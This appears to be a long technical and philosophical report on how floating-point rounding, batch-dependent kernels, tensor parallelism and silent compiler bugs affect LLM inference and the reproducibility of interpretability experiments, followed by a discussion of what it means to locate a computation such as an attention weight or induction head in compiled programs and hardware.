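A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A program that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts 100,000,000 before adding 1 gets 1.

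Most numbers in a transformer are long sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, each number in an MLP layer's output is a sum of 14,336 products, and the kernel determines the order of addition. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), that order can change with the tile size, the number of accumulators and the number of parts the kernel splits the sum into. Libraries such as cuBLAS choose these settings to suit the GPU and the shape of the matrices. The matrix units in different generations of NVIDIA GPUs also round differently. Even a nominally 32-bit multiplication often starts by rounding its inputs to TF32, which keeps only 10 binary digits after the first.

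Splitting a layer across GPUs has a similar effect. Suppose three neurons contribute 256, 1 and 1 to one dimension of the residual stream. Bfloat16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. A single GPU that adds the three contributions in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounds will store 258. With two GPUs, the first might hold the first two neurons and get 257, which is halfway between two bfloat16 numbers and rounds to 256. If the GPUs exchange partial results in bfloat16, the all-reduce adds 256 and 1, and the total rounds to 256 again.

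### Eighty answers to one question

The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where a program always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model. The company requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions had the same first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace came next, which 992 completions gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

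Thinking Machines found that the order in which parallel GPU threads finish does not cause the nondeterminism in LLM inference. This contradicts a common explanation, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also gives. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. Some kernels do add numbers in the order they arrive, but a typical forward pass uses none of them.

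The result for a row can depend on the batch size. When a batch has many rows, there is enough work for each processor to compute whole sums. When it has few, some processors would otherwise be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several processors and add the parts at the end. In one test, Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including the same one, by the same matrix. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million. On a server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model, which a user can neither see nor control.

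Even identical batches may give different results in a megakernel. In the Llama-1B megakernel, instructions probably add their shares of the MLP output to the residual stream in whatever order they finish, so rounding could differ between identical runs. A megakernel can avoid this by fixing the order of additions in every sum. The individual developer phanerozoic does this in *model-as-a-kernel* and reports bit-identical results from repeated runs.

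Thinking Machines solved this by writing kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. For attention, the kernel splits the keys into parts of a fixed size. For example, it would split 1,000 keys into three parts of 256 and one of 232, rather than into four parts of 250 because four processors were free. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

The remedy makes serving slower. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. SGLang later added a deterministic mode, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a measurement in which this mode reduced the throughput of Llama-3 models on H100 GPUs by up to 52%.

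The attention kernel also affects how much the output varies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials in which SGLang processed prompts of different lengths in random batches. For the prompts with a 2,048-token prefix, it produced 18 distinct outputs with FlashInfer, 10 with FlashAttention-3 and 13 with a Triton kernel. In deterministic mode, each kernel produced only one.

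### Changing the number of GPUs

An order that stays the same for every batch size can still change with the number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran models with 12 combinations of GPU count (1, 2, 4 or 8, using tensor parallelism) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They sampled with fixed random seeds, so any variation came from the arithmetic. The table gives the average number of distinct outputs per prompt on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

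| Model | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Fixed order across GPUs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |

With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B gave a different output for every combination. Changing only the number of GPUs changed its accuracy by over 4%.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the two sums in each layer that tensor parallelism divides among GPUs, one over heads and one over neurons. The rounding difference enters when the all-reduce combines the components' contributions, so every component in later layers reads a slightly different residual stream. Pipeline parallelism does not have this problem because it leaves every sum on one GPU.

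The solution is to add in the order set by a fixed binary tree. With eight tiles, for example, the program always adds tiles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, then keeps adding the results in pairs until one sum remains. Two GPUs would each compute half of the tree, and a single GPU would compute all of it in the same order. Together with the batch-invariant kernels, this method increased the response time of Qwen3-8B on four GPUs by 22% to 63%.

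### Silent errors in torch.compile

Rounding differences start small, even if they can eventually change the text a model generates, but a compiler bug can cause a large error immediately and may produce no error message. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,542 closed reports that mentioned torch.compile, filed between April 2023 and April 2025. After removing feature requests, crashes, duplicates and unconfirmed cases, they had 116 bugs that made a compiled model give wrong outputs without warning. Six types account for 106 of them.

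| Stage | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the graph | 18 | The compiler ignores code that replaces addition with multiplication |
| Reusing a compiled graph | 5 | A counter appears to stop after a few runs |
| Breaking operations into simpler ones | 21 | A negative dimension number puts an array's dimensions in the wrong order |
| Generating low-level code | 23 | A special function uses a less accurate formula |
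| Changing arrays in place | 25 | A change to a view of an array does not reach the array |
| Keeping track of memory layout | 14 | An operation expects an array's numbers in a different order |

Several of these could easily affect an interpretability experiment. In the first example, the user's code intercepts each addition and multiplies instead, much as a hook replaces one value with another. For an input of 3, the model should return 3 × 3 = 9, but the compiled version returned 3 + 3 = 6. If the replacement had been an ablation, the researcher would have concluded that the component did nothing.

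In the second example, the model uses a counter to read the next entry of a list on each run, and should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because its guards did not detect that the counter was still changing. If the counter had selected which head to ablate, the last three runs would all have ablated the same head.

Bugs in the largest group typically occur when a program creates a second name for part of an array and then changes the array through that name. A researcher who patches one head by overwriting its 128 columns in an array that holds all the heads may be doing this.

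These counts don't give the probability that a particular experiment is wrong, because many of the bugs affect rare functions or unusual inputs. The sample also probably misses some bugs, since it contains only those that somebody noticed and developers fixed. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark, and none of those in graph capture or reuse. Li and colleagues built a tool around the patterns they had found, and it discovered 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Such bugs can also seriously affect ordinary language models. An earlier one prevented OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training.

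### Anthropic's missing tokens

A fault can also occur after the learned components have run. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened answers from the company's language model, Claude, between August and early September 2025. One bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. Another, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in the code that chooses the next token on TPUs.

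Claude normally picks each token at random from only the most probable ones, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. On TPUs, the calculations are spread over many chips, so finding these tokens requires sorting numbers across chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should have picked that token. Its engineers added a workaround and later found the cause. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector units work in 32 bits, and by default the XLA compiler may convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used different precisions. In a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.501. One operation finds this maximum in 32 bits. Another keeps only tokens whose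 probability reaches the maximum, but it uses bfloat16 values, in which 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so it drops the top token.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. Removing the workaround exposed a different bug. The program used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation should make mistakes only among the least probable of those tokens, but as compiled by XLA, it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after top-k and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company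 switched to an exact top-k and moved some other operations to 32 bits.

Studying Claude's attention heads and MLP layers would not have revealed the top-k bug, because they could all have been working correctly. They produce a score for each possible token, and the fault was in what the program did with the scores. A patching experiment usually measures those scores, so it stops before the faulty step. The bug was not in the weights either, and Anthropic's test code for the top-k operation gave correct results on CPUs. Even a complete recording of activations from the live service would have shown normal processing up to the wrong token, and then normal processing of the text that included it.

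Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A direct check on the program would have worked better, such as testing whether it always chooses the highest-scoring token at temperature zero.

### Probes at different batch sizes

No published experiment appears to repeat an activation-patching or circuit result with different attention kernels or serving engines. The nearest evidence concerns probes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of sentences or detect spam, then compared each probe's classifications of the same examples when the model ran with different batch sizes and number formats.

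At the end of the prompt, changing only the batch size in bfloat16 moved Llama's residual stream by about 1.3% of its length. The noise had no consistent direction and grew little from layer to layer. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed between two runs, across all the changes of batch size and format. The last two columns separate examples where both runs had generated the same tokens at the positions checked from examples where they had not.

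| Where the probe reads | All examples | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changed verdicts at tokens after the prompt thus occurred because the probe read different text, not because of rounding in the values it read. Most of these changes did not show up in the probes' accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token, because nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. In 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

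In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered 2.1% of the model's next tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the end of the prompt, because the two highest-scoring tokens are often nearly tied. A patching experiment that measures scores should therefore be more stable than one that counts how often the top token changes.

Khatri used one software stack, batches of at most 16 and no tensor parallelism, and the probes only read values. Changing the engine can have a larger effect on generated text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only the engine shifted the success rate of jailbreak prompts against a 7-billion-parameter model by 8.9 percentage points. An experiment measuring how a head affects refusals in generated text could therefore give different results in vLLM and in the reference implementation, even if the head works the same way in both.

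A direct test of patching would keep the weights and text fixed and measure each head's effect in several programs, such as ordinary attention and FlashAttention, on one GPU and on four. It would compare the sizes of the effects, the ranking of the heads and the resulting circuits. The method of altering the input or removing a component would also have to stay fixed, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that it can affect the result too. As a control, the researcher could overwrite each value with itself. This should have no effect, so any change in the output would come from the hook, as in DMI-Lib's tests, where lost fusions changed Qwen3's output.

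### How large an effect has to be

Until someone does such a test, a rough calculation can give an idea of the necessary margin. A typical patching experiment takes the difference between the scores of two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and measures how much the patch changes it. The result depends on four scores, each with its own rounding error. phanerozoic reports that, for a small model, two ways of computing attention in the same library gave scores that differed by 0.12 to 0.15 on average. Taking the higher figure, and assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the measured effect on one prompt is

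$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.15}{0.80} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \sqrt{4} \approx 0.27$$

The first factor converts an average difference into a standard deviation, the second gives one program's share of it, and the third combines the four scores. The resulting estimate is probably too high for a patch in a late layer, because the patched and unpatched runs share all the rounding errors from earlier layers.

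If a researcher tests one head chosen in advance, an effect of $3\sigma$, or about 0.8, should have the same sign in another program about 98% of the time. A head picked out by scanning all 1,024 needs a larger effect, because about three heads would exceed $3\sigma$ by chance even if none had any effect. At $4\sigma$, or about 1.1, the expected number falls below 0.1.

Averaging over 100 prompts makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so average effects of 0.08 and 0.11 would be enough. This works only if the errors are not all in the same direction. Khatri's results support this assumption for changes in batch size, but converting to eight-bit weights, for instance, might shift the results for every prompt in a similar direction.

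The margin a researcher needs also depends on the claim. To show that one head matters more than another, the researcher should compare the gap between their effects with the error in that gap, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the error in one effect. If a circuit is defined as all components above a cutoff, what matters is each component's distance from the cutoff, so a component close to it may drop out in another program even if its effect is large. The figure of 0.27 comes from one developer's measurements, so researchers would do better to estimate $\sigma$ for their own model by running the same patch in a few programs.

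By this standard, the main induction-head results should carry over easily, since removing the top heads cut Llama's recall on patterned strings by about three quarters. But even a large effect is no safeguard if the compiled program silently omits the intervention. A researcher can test for this by first making a change that is certain to affect the scores, such as zeroing an entire layer's output, and checking that the compiled model's scores change as they do in the reference implementation.

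## What a claim about location can mean

Even if ablating a head has the same effect in every program that runs the model, some of those programs may have no array, register or processor that corresponds to the head. The table compares five of a model's values across the fused, compiled and divided programs.

| Value | Stored in main memory | Whole | In one place | Recoverable | Changeable by itself |
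|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight | No, with FlashAttention | No, the kernel holds only an unnormalised exponential | No | Yes, from the query, key and log-sum | Only by correcting the head's output or rewriting the kernel |
| Head output (weighted average of values) | Yes, in most programs | Yes, once the kernel has merged any split keys | Usually, on one GPU | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron activation | Usually, but not in FlashFormer | Yes | Usually, on one GPU | Yes, from the MLP's input | Yes, if the program stores it |
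| MLP output | Sometimes | Only after the all-reduce | No, if GPUs share the layer | Yes, from the neuron activations | Yes, by changing the residual stream |
| Residual stream | Yes, sometimes as two tensors | Yes, once the program has added the tensors | No, if GPUs hold copies or pieces | Yes | Yes, if the researcher changes every copy |

The results in the head's row would be worse if "output" meant the 4,096 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream, because even the reference implementation does not compute those separately. Recovery is an easy standard to meet, since anyone with the weights and the prompt can rerun the model and recompute any value.

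### An argument against location claims

The gaps in the table suggest an argument against location claims in general:

1. To say that a computation happens in a component is to say that it happens in a particular physical part of the machine.
2. In a compiled program, no separable physical part matches the component.
3. Location claims about compiled models are therefore false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is too general. It is true of a single attention weight in FlashAttention but false of a neuron under tensor parallelism, because the neuron's three weight vectors and its activation are on one GPU. Even someone who accepts the first premise should therefore reject only some location claims.

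One can also reject the first premise and say that "where" refers to the computational graph. Similarly, a programmer's claim that a bug is in line 40 is true or false regardless of which registers the compiler used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a version of this view using three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level its representations and steps, and the implementation level how a physical device carries them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put matrix multiplications and hardware at the implementation level, and hold that explanations of a model belong at a higher level, with stages that should be "locatable" in the model's layers.

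The best objection is that one model has many graphs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer. But at a layer boundary in vLLM, the residual stream is the sum of two tensors, so identifying the activations at each layer requires choosing a graph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level and that experiments on models are "perfectly reproducible". These claims are reasonable for a model's formal definition, but less so when a server gives 80 different answers to the same question or a compiler drops an intervention without warning.

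Someone who keeps the first premise can reply that a scattered part is still physical. A file is on a disk even if its blocks are far apart, and an MLP layer split over eight GPUs is on those eight GPUs. This reply works well for the MLP layer, but less well when the scattered parts overlap. In FlashAttention, the log-sum of a row helps determine every attention weight in that row, so the physical basis of one weight includes much of the basis of the others. And if any collection of physical states can count as a component's location, it is hard to see how a location claim could be false.

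Limiting the claim to the reference implementation, where researchers did the experiment, is more cautious, but it leaves out the programs that users mostly run. The two kinds of program give nearly the same outputs because one is an algebraic rewriting of the other, and an explanation that held for only one would not account for that agreement. There are also several reference implementations, and TransformerLens alone can give two different normalised vectors for the same model, depending on whether it folds the weights.

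Of the three, the graph reading fits the experiments best, since researchers specify a patch by naming a variable in the model's code. Anyone who adopts this reading still has to explain how the graph relates to a machine whose variables are different.

### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer such an account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They describe both the detailed system and the simpler computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. A hard intervention, such as activation patching, replaces some of these functions with constants. Other interventions replace a function with a different function.

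Let $L$ be the detailed model, $H$ the simpler one and $i$ an intervention on $L$. The map $\omega$ turns interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$, and $\tau$ turns the values of $L$'s variables into values of $H$'s. Together they are an exact transformation if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simpler model with it. The two models' results must match under each of these interventions as well as with no intervention.

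A constructive abstraction is a stricter case. The value of each variable in the simpler model depends only on the values of its own group of variables in the detailed model. These groups cannot overlap, but they can leave out some of the detailed model's variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The simple algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and an output that compares them. In a small network they built by hand, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ for the first pair, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For inputs 3 and 5 the neurons are 0 and 2, and for inputs 4 and 4 they are both 0.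 The pair matches exactly when both neurons are 0, so these two neurons form the group for "the first pair matches".

Another of their examples has no such group for the second pair. Its variable $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and $D_2$ is the final answer, which the system computes directly from all four inputs. Neither variable alone determines whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, so one can describe the same states with $D_1$ and a new variable for whether $D_1 = D_2$. Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one change of variables like this a translation.

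Translation makes interventions more complicated. Making the system treat the first pair as matching requires setting $D_1$ to 1 and also replacing the function for $D_2$ with one that checks only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from a suitable class. In earlier experiments with networks trained on the pairs task, groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables only after a translation, in this case a rotation of a hidden layer.

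### Does FlashAttention implement attention weights?

Geiger and colleagues do not apply their definitions to GPU kernels, so the following analysis is this report's own. It uses exact arithmetic and the four-key example, in which the scores are 0, ln 2, ln 4 and 0, the values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the output is 2.625. The detailed model is the FlashAttention loop with two keys per block. It ends with exponentials of 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.25, a rescaling factor of 0.5, a sum of 2 and an accumulator of 5.25.

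The scores pass the constructive test when we match each score in the graph to the same score in the kernel, match the two outputs, and leave out everything else. Changing key 3's score from ln 4 to 0 gives an output of 2.4 in both models, and setting it to minus infinity gives 2.25 in both. Any other change to the scores also gives the same output in both models.

Single attention weights cannot each be matched to a separate group of the kernel's variables. Key 3's weight is 1/2, which is its exponential, 1, divided by the final sum, 2, so its group would have to include both numbers. Key 4's group would also have to include the final sum, but groups cannot share variables. Leaving the sum out of key 3's group does not help, because setting the exponential to zero in the kernel also lowers the sum from 2 to 1. The output is then 2.25, the same result as masking the score, whereas setting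 key 3's weight to zero in standard attention gives 1.125.

FlashAttention has no variable for each attention weight, partly because all the weights depend on the same sum and partly because of when it divides by that sum. Standard attention uses the same sum but divides each exponential by it before averaging the values, so each weight has its own variable. FlashAttention first adds up the values multiplied by their exponentials, then divides the total by the sum once at the end.

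A whole row of weights does pass, if the graph treats the row as a single four-number variable. The row's group contains the four exponentials, the rescaling factor and the final sum. Setting key 3's exponential to zero while holding the sum at 2 corresponds to a row of 0.125, 0.25, 0 and 0.125, and both models then give 1.125. FlashAttention therefore implements each token's attention pattern in the strict sense, but not the individual weights. The pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues sets whole patterns, so it only requires whole rows to pass.

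Translation restores the single weights by replacing each exponential with the corresponding weight and keeping the sum and the rescaling factor. The sum and the factor are both positive, so the change can always be reversed. Setting key 3's weight to zero now means rewriting the kernel so that the key counts towards the running sum but not the accumulator, which a researcher could do. Setting the weight to 0.3 is harder, because the kernel would need to use 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for key 3 in the accumulator before the final sum, 2, was available. It is easier to correct the output afterwards, which gives 2.625 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.025.

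This translation is not linear, because it divides one variable by another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most interpretability papers allow only linear maps between a model and an algorithm. This restriction would exclude key 3's weight but allow its logarithm, which is the score minus the log-sum, here ln 4 − ln 8, and therefore linear. Since the weight and its logarithm determine each other, the restriction seems a poor way to decide whether the kernel implements attention weights.

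### Rocks, walls and unrestricted mappings

If translations are unrestricted, almost anything can implement almost anything. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven distinct stages. If we label the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered stages B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as an automaton that alternates between states A and B would. John Searle similarly argued that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar.

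The same trick would work for location claims. Someone could record a GPU's memory during a single reply, find some bits that happened to change in the right order, and call them the induction head.

Chalmers replies that an implementation has to support claims about what would have happened under other conditions. If the system were in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it would have to move to one that counts as B. The automaton's unused transitions would also need physical counterparts. The bits in the GPU recording would probably fail this test, because overwriting them might not change the reply in the right way. Patching experiments test for this kind of dependence.

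But Chalmers also shows that the requirement is weaker than it looks. Any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it meets the requirement for every automaton without inputs. If the system also records all its inputs, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a device that has such a dial and record and always outputs zero would implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. Serving programs keep the prompt in memory, so by this standard a server with a dial would implement any model that gave the same replies, whatever that model's heads did.

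Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components that can vary independently. In an implementation, each component must have its own physical region. A false implementation would then have to record the entire previous state in every component. With three components, the record would triple in length at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such systems are still logically possible and that his account should exclude them.

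Chalmers suspects that the demand for separate regions, which seems to support the argument against location claims, is too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, a value can be wherever there is free space, and a pointer keeps track of it. PyTorch treats the residual stream in much the same way. Chalmers suggests that in such cases the machine implements a more complicated automaton under the strict conditions, and that this automaton has a purely mathematical relation to the original one. This account suits a compiled transformer well, because the GPU implements the compiled program, with its tiles, counters and pointers, and algebra relates that program to the graph.

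The triviality problem returns in a stronger form for neural networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under what they consider reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as one likes. As Geiger and colleagues summarize the assumptions, the network must give the right outputs, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and have a roughly one-to-one relation between successive layers. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition of implementation. In their view, implementation in this minimal sense guarantees control over the system, but a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

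### Is a computational explanation a causal one?

All of this assumes that explaining a computation means explaining causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues cite Gualtiero Piccinini's 2015 book *Physical Computation* as denying this. But according to Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation: A Mechanistic Account*, Piccinini treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation, which refers to a system's components, their functions and their organisation. So Piccinini seems to deny only that causal structure is enough to explain a computation.

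Rusanen and Lappi (2016) go further in *On computational explanations* and argue that such explanations track formal dependencies that are not causal. For example, softmax weights sum to one, so masking one key raises the weights of the others, however the hardware computes them.

Piccinini's view has an advantage when programs go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a computer that should compute one function but, because of a fault, gives the output of another. On a purely causal account, the computer has computed the other function, whereas on Piccinini's account it has malfunctioned. Piccinini's account better suits the top-k bug in Claude's servers, where the compiled operation returned tokens it should have excluded. Causal abstraction can show that the program and the graph differ, but not which of them is wrong.

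Neither objection weakens location claims much. Whatever computational explanation is in general, a claim based on ablating or patching a head is about what happens when someone intervenes. Piccinini also holds that computations "can be defined independently of the physical media that implement them", a passage quoted in *Physical Computation*, BSPS's review of his book. If he is right, a claim about a step in the computation need not refer to a particular piece of silicon.

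The Brains Blog's *mapping robustly mechanisms out* describes Piccinini's newer work with Neal Anderson as a move away from the mechanistic framework and towards restrictions on mappings. Their main restriction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that all physical states that map to the same computational state must be equally informative about how the computation will continue. Putnam's rock fails this test because anyone who knows which of its seven stages it is in also knows how many steps remain, which can't be worked out from state A alone.

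### Which mappings to allow

A claim such as "this GPU performs induction in head 5 of layer 7" needs at least two mappings, one from the algorithm to the graph and another from the graph to the compiled program. The triviality theorem mainly threatens the first, which researchers have to discover and often fit to data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) accordingly defines an explanation as a part of the graph together with a mapping that assigns meanings to its states. Engineers and compilers determine the second when they rewrite the program, without information about what any head computes.

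It seems reasonable to require that the rewriting rules fix the mapping from graph to program in advance for all inputs, and that applying the mapping takes little work compared with running the model. The translation for attention weights meets both requirements, because recovering a weight takes the same few steps for any text. The bits picked out of one GPU recording fail the first, because there is no rule for finding them on the next prompt. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar idea precise: the preferred mapping is the one with the shortest program for turning a physical description into a computational one.

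The mapping from algorithm to graph needs a different test, because a complicated map can compute the answer itself. For example, a map that reads a token's residual stream, finds the earlier copy of the token and looks up what followed it could report the right answer for induction even if no head had performed induction. Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what the model does on inputs that nobody used to find the mapping. For an induction head, one could fit the map on random tokens and test it on computer code. Geiger and colleagues use this standard to partly justify the usual preference for linear maps, since variables that the system itself can easily read are more likely to matter on new inputs. But they expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and the purpose.

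### Which of the equal graphs?

These restrictions still leave many graphs that give the same outputs in exact arithmetic. A graph of Llama can have 8 sets of keys or 32, its residual stream can be rotated in any way, and a head can have separate queries and keys or a single QK product. If "where" refers to the graph, we need a reason to prefer one graph or a way to avoid choosing.

Training adjusts a set of weight matrices, but it doesn't single out an order of operations that could define where the components are. Programs that compute the same function of the same matrices have the same gradients, apart from rounding. Meta also trained Llama 3 on thousands of GPUs in several arrangements, so the program that ran during training was not the reference implementation.

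That choice of matrices matters for predicting further training. Suppose a score is the product of a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, and we raise it with one step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. Each weight grows by 0.01 times the other, so the score goes from 6 to 2.03 × 3.02 = 6.13. Another model with weights of 20 and 0.3 also has a score of 6, but the same step raises it to 20.003 × 0.5 = 10.0. Geiger and colleagues count predicting the effects of fine-tuning among the things people want from an explanation, and the trained matrices are the right ones to describe for that purpose. The difference between 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 is irrelevant to explaining what the finished model does with a prompt.

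Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which gives some reason to prefer the simplest graph, but measures of simplicity disagree about which graph that is. Separate query and key matrices have far fewer parameters than the QK product, while using the product reduces the number of intermediate values because the head no longer computes queries or keys. In Llama, however, each distance between tokens requires a different product, so the graph with fewer steps is not simple either.

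Simplicity does help with redundant graphs. One can split any attention head into two that share its queries and keys but each take a different half of its value dimensions. The two heads then have the same attention pattern, and their outputs sum to the original head's output. "Induction happens in one head" would be false of the new graph, although the model computes the same function. A rule that merges heads with identical patterns fixes this without a general theory of simplicity.

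The remaining option is to claim only what is the same in every equal graph. Taken literally, this leaves nothing to claim about the model's internals, because a table listing the output for every possible prompt is also an equal graph, and it has no heads. The set of graphs has to be smaller, and a natural choice is the graphs reachable through the rewrites engineers use, such as fusing operations, packing or absorbing matrices, rotating the residual stream and splitting sums across GPUs.

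Attention weights are the same across that set, and so is the effect of a head's contribution on the final scores. The induction-head test uses only these two, attention weights for prefix matching and scores for copying, so a head that passes it in one of these graphs passes it in all of them. A neuron's activation can change sign or size, but its contribution to the residual stream stays the same up to a rotation. A claim about dimension 17 of a query or dimension 300 of the residual stream can be true in one graph and false in another.

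Requiring a location claim to hold across separately trained networks would be too strict. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock face. Earlier researchers had found two different circuits for this task, known as the clock and the pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle. With 12 positions, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees. After attention, the clock circuit has a point on the circle at the sum of the angles, 120 degrees. The pizza circuit has the midpoint of the two points, which is inside the circle at 60 degrees, and later steps have to compute the answer from it.

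McCracken and colleagues argue that both carry out one abstract algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to certain positions on the circle. But the angle sum appears at different stages in the two circuits. The shared description therefore covers more networks than a description of either circuit would, but it can't specify where the angles are added.

For claims about a finished model, invariance across the usual rewrites, with identical heads merged, is the best of these options. It keeps the components that interpretability experiments test and discards details that engineers can change at will. But the list of usual rewrites depends on current engineering, so a new kind of optimisation could turn an established claim about the model into a claim about a single program.

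### Llama in fixed circuits

The running example now exists as a chip that seems to satisfy the first premise of the argument against location claims. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. Its demonstrator, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas lists an area of 815 square millimetres, 53 billion transistors and, by its own measurement, a speed of over 17,000 tokens per second for one user. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that AMD has since bought the company, and that switching to a different model requires a new chip and takes about two months.

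Dividing the chip's area by the model's 8 billion parameters gives about 0.1 square micrometres per parameter. One head's query and output matrices have about a million entries, so they would take up roughly a tenth of a square millimetre on average. This is an upper estimate, because other circuits need space too. In principle, an engineer could point to the place or places on the chip that hold an induction head's weights.

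Such an address would support some new predictions. For example, a manufacturing defect at those coordinates would damage that head in particular, and in the same place every time the chip ran. We could not tell from the address that the head performs induction, because establishing that would still require prefix matching and ablation. Mirroring the layout would change every address without changing the explanation of what the head does.

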